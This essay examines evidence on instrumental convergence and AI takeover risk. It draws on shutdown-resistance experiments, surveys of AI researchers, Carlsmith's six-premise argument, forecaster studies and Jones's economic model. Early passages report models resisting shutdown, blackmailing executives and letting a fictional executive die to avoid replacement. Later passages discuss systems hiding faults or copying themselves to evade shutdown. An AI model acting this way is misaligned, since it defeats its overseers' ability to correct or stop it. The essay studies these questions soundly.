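In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines an argument that starts from such experiments. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too. The argument then concludes that some future systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute the claims about ordinary resistance. He thinks the evidence for the conclusion is far too weak, and gives four reasons, using Palisade's study as his example:

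- The task involved no catastrophe, or even any significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind test.

Grok 4 resisted shutdown more often than o3 and GPT-5 only when the models had been told to allow it. Without that instruction, all three resisted about as often. There are now more studies, but their results are mixed. The fact that models blackmailed executives in one simulation is weak evidence of how Claude Opus 4.6 will behave when setting up user accounts, and vice versa.

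Anthropic ran a test in which models could let a fictional executive die to avoid being replaced, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. But Anthropic called the setup extremely contrived, and one fictional death is still far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 on whether each test measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. Part of their reply to demands for stronger evidence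 is that no responsible experiment could observe loss of control directly. For the most dangerous abilities, they argue, researchers may never be able to safely produce results that apply in real use.

If so, people should expect strong evidence to be lacking whether or not the danger is real. Waiting for strong evidence could also mean waiting until a system had done something irreversible. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

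This is a reason to take weak evidence seriously, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results over null ones, and that even these studies supported only a weak judgement. They recommend sustained investment in better tests and warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

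## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers have measured whether they know the term "instrumental convergence", whether they agree with something like the claim, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. These are separate questions. A researcher who has never heard the term may still expect an advanced AI to protect itself, and one who knows the literature may accept the thesis but think developers will keep such systems under control.

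### Knowing the term

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the term "instrumental convergence" and several related claims. They were about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

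Respondents rated how well they knew each term on a five-point scale, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but the detailed results don't support this. In those results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it.

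Even so, few AI researchers knew the term well. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of it. For comparison, 33% of all respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical model.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature, which would produce the same correlation.

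As a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, such as an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment or a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Respondents rated the same claims before and after reading, and their answers barely changed. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments, although five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of familiarity.

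### Similar views on drives, different views on danger

The statement closest to the thesis was "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and 51% agreed with it. The table gives each group's average rating of this and four other statements, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

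| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

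The groups barely differ on whether AI systems will develop these drives, but they are up to two points apart on whether people overstate the risks. So disagreement about something like the thesis can't explain much of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. The groups disagree far more about how close AGI is, whether current methods lead to it and whether people could switch it off.

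However, safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. All their averages are multiples of one seventh (3.71 is 26/7, for example), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had disagreed instead of agreeing that drives would emerge, the group's average would have fallen from 3.71 to 3.43, almost level with the academics. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. To match the academics on whether people overstate the risks, three of the seven would have had to move from one end of the scale to the other.

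The statement's wording also makes it an imperfect test of the thesis. Someone who accepts the thesis might disagree with the statement because, like Bostrom, they find the word "drive" misleading. Someone else might agree with it because they expect AI systems to imitate the people in their training data. Agreeing doesn't imply that the drives would be strong enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

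Although the group averages differed little, respondents across the whole sample who expected instrumental drives were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought that people generally overstate the risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated in public debate and still deserve specialists' attention.

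### When to build AGI

Field also asked when people should build AGI. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. No group came close to agreeing, but safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, and about a third wanted rapid development.

Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who would never build AGI. This makes sense, because delay adds little safety if people can correct any mistake by switching the system off. But the survey doesn't show whether the preference or the belief came first. Someone who wanted AGI soon for its medical benefits might be more willing to believe in a reliable off switch. Other technical beliefs followed a similar pattern.

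Someone who accepts the thesis can still think either that an AI could prevent its own shutdown or that it couldn't, because that depends on the AI's abilities and on the precautions people take.

### Whether future systems will seek power

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted. All had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

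Grace and her colleagues asked about 650 AI researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Opinions varied widely, but most of the researchers did not expect even some of these systems to seek power.

This seems to conflict with the 51% in Field's survey who expected drives for self-preservation and control, but Field asked about "sufficiently advanced" systems without giving a date. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, so many may have thought systems in 2043 would not be advanced enough. Someone could also accept Goal Realization but expect developers to prevent power-seeking through training, which would lower their forecast for real systems.

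Other respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 41% called this a very important problem and 13% placed it among the most important in the field. Most considered it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Many AI researchers therefore seem to take misalignment seriously without expecting AI systems to seek power soon, although different people answered the questions on each topic.

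### How wording changes the odds

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second was how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third limited the first question to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%.

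An inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Perhaps describing how the catastrophe would happen made it easier to imagine. But the difference looks larger than it is because people tend to answer in round numbers. With the general wording, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% for the version about control, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

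The same caution applies to the newest edition, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, with a response rate of 10%. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. But across the three wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, which suggests that opinion changed much less than the medians indicate.

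AI Impacts had also asked what pace of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace over the next five years | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share who preferred a slower pace hardly changed. Portfolio gives no new figure on whether AI systems will seek power. It does report that 46% thought powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe and 83% for AI spreading false information.

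Wording can have much larger effects than these. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those asked a differently worded question. AI researchers are probably harder to sway because they are more used to numbers, but a median of 5% is still a rough guess.

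Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. In the study, a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic. A severe cyberattack could cause that without threatening humanity's survival, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds next to the AI Impacts results.

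### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and wanted funding for research that would do so.

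Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction left out how it would happen and what the AI could do.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are worried about existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys by arguing that policymakers lack reliable models and already act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than unstated ones. The survey answers also count against the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

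AI Impacts also argues that worried researchers did not distort the sample. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These respondents would have had no special reason to take part.

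This is a good answer to the charge that only worried people responded, but Dietterich complained mainly about the questions. One part of that complaint matters little. The general extinction question, about "future AI advances", didn't tell people to assume that machines will outperform them at everything, yet its median answer was 5%, the same as for a question that did. It is harder to rule out that mentioning extinction made people give it more weight than they otherwise would, and this effect might be strongest among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

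### Asking for one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote their own answers, which avoided suggesting one to them. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question.

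Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and his co-authors conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mostly about what people will do with it.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although the AI Impacts question combines disempowerment with extinction. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of the answers, since one answer could belong to several. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", but still finds, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns.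 That seems right, because related worries about how people use AI make up nearly a quarter of the answers.

Even if few researchers name extinction as their biggest worry, that is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but is nearly certain that it will fill the internet with false information, may well name misinformation as her biggest worry. Misinformation also came first when AI Impacts asked about eleven possible dangers in 2023, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

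In the London survey too, respondents' views varied with how far they expected AI to advance. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. AI Impacts replies that its sampling was better. It paid respondents and had a 15% response rate, compared with about 4% for the London survey, which offered no payment. Both criticisms have some merit. The AI Impacts sample is probably more representative of the researchers it set out to study, while the open question better shows what researchers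 worry about unprompted.

### Who answered, and when

The choice of respondents can greatly affect survey results, as one extreme example shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the general extinction question from people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried about extinction.

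Samples of AI researchers leave people out in less obvious ways. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that the AI Impacts survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences. The survey's newest edition probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

None of these surveys reports philosophers' answers separately. Philosophers have written many of the arguments for and against the thesis, but their papers don't show how common each view is among philosophers. Those who find the thesis obvious may see little reason to write about it.

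All three research teams collected their answers before the 2025 experiments in which models resisted shutdown and blackmailed executives. A newer poll, which Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026, included only 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half supported either slowing or stopping it. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% had preferred slower progress. Opinion may have shifted, but the new poll is small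 and used a different question.

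## Why people who accept the thesis give different odds of catastrophe

Someone who reports a 5% chance of catastrophe has combined several judgements into one number, and a survey that asks only for that number can't show which judgements other people would dispute. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose version of the case for AI risk Thorstad criticises, separates the judgements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so a reader who rejects the total can see which probability they disagree with.

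### Six premises

The argument concerns "strategic systems", used here to mean AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They understand how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Depends on instrumental convergence? |
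|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | No |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Yes |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Yes |
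| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Partly |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them to get a total of about 5%. He did not put much weight on the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

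The first two premises are about technology and incentives, and the last is about what makes the future valuable. The third and fourth need a reason to expect that an AI might seek power rather than just have some more ordinary fault, and instrumental convergence is that reason. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, sends it all to one. This fault could do serious harm, but it would not threaten humanity's whole future unless the AI also did something like hack into other computers or resist attempts to take it off the grid.

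The fifth premise depends only partly on the thesis. The thesis explains why such systems would keep gathering power and resist correction, but their success would depend on their abilities and on how people responded.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking separately, much as Thorstad does. Someone can be sure that misaligned systems would seek power and still doubt that capable systems will be misaligned.

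### What the thesis leaves open

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the thesis but gives premise 3 only a 40% chance. These views are consistent because his version of the thesis is fairly modest. He thinks that if a strategic system makes plans to achieve faulty goals, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible situation. Premise 3, however, is about the situations that a deployed system will actually meet.

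A system might be willing to seek power but never find it worthwhile, if developers limited its abilities and monitored what it did. People make similar choices about money. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely returns are too low, but Carlsmith says most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

Carlsmith gives other reasons for doubting premise 3. Training that penalises visible power-seeking may prevent much of it, and ordinary testing should reveal many faults before deployment. A system could hide its faults by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. Training might also produce a system with faulty goals that never considers plans for gaining power. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was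 capable of noticing.

Even complete confidence in premises 3 and 4 would not make catastrophe likely on his other numbers. With both at 100%, the total would be

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20.

The remaining 80% comes mostly from the chance that nobody can build strategic systems by 2070, that nobody has much reason to, or that people stop them in time. A little comes from the chance that losing control would not be a catastrophe.

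### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review a draft, and Carlsmith published their comments and probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He later added the forecasts of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. The table shows the superforecasters' combined medians from May 2023, along with estimates from eight of the reviewers and Carlsmith.

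| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Harder to align | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
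| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The clearest example is Aschenbrenner, who gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, including the two that depend most on instrumental convergence. His overall probability of catastrophe was still only a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected strategic systems to take longer to arrive. He also thought people could correct dangerous systems fairly easily unless progress was extremely fast or many systems deceived people together for a long time. If people failed to correct them, he thought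 the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than human ones.

Excluding Thorstad's, the estimates vary most for premise 5, from 5% to 95%. They range from 10% to 80% for premise 1 and from 15% to 75% for premise 3. Estimates for premise 4, which is about power-seeking itself, vary proportionally less, from 25% to 95%. So most of these people disagree mainly about when the systems will arrive, how hard they are to align and whether people could stop them.

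Estimates for premise 3 are harder to interpret, because a low number could reflect doubts about instrumental convergence or optimism about training. Garfinkel was sceptical of the thesis as Carlsmith stated it, and he also thought it might be easy to select systems that do not seek power. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument for the thesis, and his 0.1% for premise 3 lowers his total more than any of his other estimates. But Levinstein, who also complained that Carlsmith had paid too little attention to how people aren't especially power-seeking, gave a total more than twice Carlsmith's. Tarsney later defended the thesis for very powerful agents, yet his total was lower than Carlsmith's.

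The 2070 deadline also affects the totals. Wallace's total is 2%, lower than Carlsmith's 5%, because he gave strategic systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by then. If they do become feasible, his numbers imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, compared with 8% on Carlsmith's. All the forecasts in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so the low figures for premise 1 don't reflect the progress since then.

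### Do long arguments make the odds too low?

Several reviewers objected to the method itself, because dividing an argument into enough steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

One reason the odds differ is that people are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that someone could add ten trivial premises to an argument. If a reader was too modest to go above 99% on each, the product would fall to about 90% for no good reason. At 90% each, it would fall to about 35%.

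People also find it hard to suppose that the earlier premises are true and then judge the next one in that light. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that developers turn out to be careless. If they are careless, two failures each have a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, so a hasty forecaster multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 25%. The right answer is

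0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41,

because seeing the first failure is strong evidence that the developers are careless.

Soares, who put the risk at 77% or more, made the more basic objection that survival requires many things to go right, so the chain of premises should belong to the argument for safety. If survival needed five separate successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival would be only about 33%. Lifland similarly wanted more attention to what success would require.

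Carlsmith discusses most of these problems in the report. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if companies deployed dangerous systems without strong incentives, and would add a percentage point or two for this. But he replies that a short argument can leave necessary steps unstated, and that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that guessing the total directly is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that things would go well and got about 95%. He admits this is a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

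Some reviewers also estimated the total probability directly, which helps test whether multiplying the probabilities of separate steps gives too low a total. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%, partly because of this concern. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to only 0.4%, and would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%, though medians need not multiply exactly, so some of that gap may not reflect bias. The bias therefore seems real, and it could make an estimate about five times too low. But it doesn't fully explain the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, whose multiplied totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred and whose direct estimates are still far apart.

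### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried having people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their premises for longer, after experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other in a larger tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

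The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a world in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
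|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little influence on the small change in the concerned group's forecasts. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups understood each other, and each could summarise the other's best arguments well. Members of both listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern, and one sceptic called it "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". The sceptics had read some of the safety literature and questioned experts about it, although Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing that literature.

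### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. The researchers compared these questions by how informative they were. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it can, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it can't, she will lower it to 15.7%. This question is informative for her because both answers are fairly likely and either would change her forecast. A question about a shocking event that she considered almost impossible would be much less informative.

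The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe for either answer to five of the questions.

| By 2030... | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone demonstrates instrumental convergence | 21% | 21% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
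| Leading alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The question about instrumental convergence was one of the least informative. The median concerned participant gave a demonstration of it a 65% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 14%. But the answer had no informational value for the median participant in either group. The concerned presumably expected AI to behave this way already. The sceptics had many other reasons for giving low odds of catastrophe. They thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, and that people would probably learn to control AI.

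The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of dangerous abilities and harmful power-seeking. The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown was one of the best for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

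Part of the reason is that sceptics could be quite open-minded and still expect to stay sceptical. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already comes to 0.1%.

For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would have followed other superforecasters, while the concerned group would have followed alignment researchers. This may be sensible, since respected colleagues would probably change their minds only if they had learned something important. But it also means the two groups could see the same events and still disagree if their colleagues interpreted those events differently.

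### Time horizons and starting assumptions

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the world's population or a severe fall in people's well-being. The median sceptic gave 30%. Either the longer period or the broader list of outcomes could explain this agreement. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, which is also broader than extinction, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. This suggests the longer period mattered a great deal, although misuse and low well-being may also have brought the groups closer.

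The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed about when very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

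These dates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics saw each extra step as another way for the argument to fail. Someone who distrusts such arguments may accept that power is useful for almost any goal and still give little weight to a forecast based on that claim.

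With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the study can't show how common either outlook is. It does show that the main obstacle to agreement for these people was neither short discussions nor ignorance of the other side's case. Several sceptics gave low odds but still considered them worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

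## What a policy conclusion needs besides the thesis

The sceptic who wanted the same response to a 1% risk as to a 25% risk was judging how much danger people should tolerate. Neither a forecast nor the instrumental convergence thesis can settle that. The thesis describes what capable agents tend to do, and a description alone doesn't imply what anyone ought to do. People with opposing aims can accept the same description and use it for different ends.

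Adding the premise that human extinction would be terrible helps, but not enough. Someone could accept both and still oppose a pause in AI development because she thinks the danger is remote, or that a pause wouldn't reduce it. To get from the thesis to a policy, a person also needs views on:

- how likely the harm is and how soon it would come
- how good or bad the possible outcomes are, and whose interests count
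- what the policy would change, given what everyone else does
- how to choose when these things are uncertain.

The thesis helps people estimate how likely the harm is and, to some extent, what a policy would change, since a plan to switch off dangerous systems is less useful if the systems will resist. It doesn't help people decide how much to value each outcome.

### Three people who agree about the risk

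Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth all accept the thesis and agree that building a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of wiping out humanity. They agree that a ten-year delay would cut the risk to 5% if every developer observed it, and that delaying would mean losing benefits worth 10 units of value. Each of them picks the option with the highest expected value.

Ines counts everyone who might live in the centuries ahead, and values a future in which humanity survives at 1,000 units. Cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units to her. That is more than the 10 units she loses by delaying, so she delays.

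Omar counts only people alive now and values their future at 100 units. The same cut in risk is worth 5 units to him, so he builds.

Ruth has the same values as Ines but sees only a 10% chance that rival developers would stop too. If they carry on, she expects the risk to stay at 10% whatever she does. Delay is worth 0.10 × 50 = 5 to her, so she builds.

Omar and Ruth support the same policy, but different evidence would change their minds. Ruth would switch to delay if she thought the chance of rivals stopping was more than 20%, while Omar would build even if they all stopped. Ruth would also sign a treaty that bound her only if her rivals joined, because she would then lose the 10 units only when she gained 50. A poll that asked them whether to build or delay would not show these differences.

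### What greater wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking to make people richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Jones values a year of life at $250,000, a typical American figure and about six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of losing a year of life is then equivalent to losing 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 years of consumption. Growth adds 0.10 years of consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

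How soon that happens depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. The ratio then climbs so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption will have risen 55-fold, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. On Jones's figures, infinite consumption would make the average American only a sixth better off. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

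People who agree about the danger could therefore differ by 35 years over how long to run the AI, only because they disagree about how much money improves a life. The answer also depends on the level of risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, and society should never switch the AI on at either value of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

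His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
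| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

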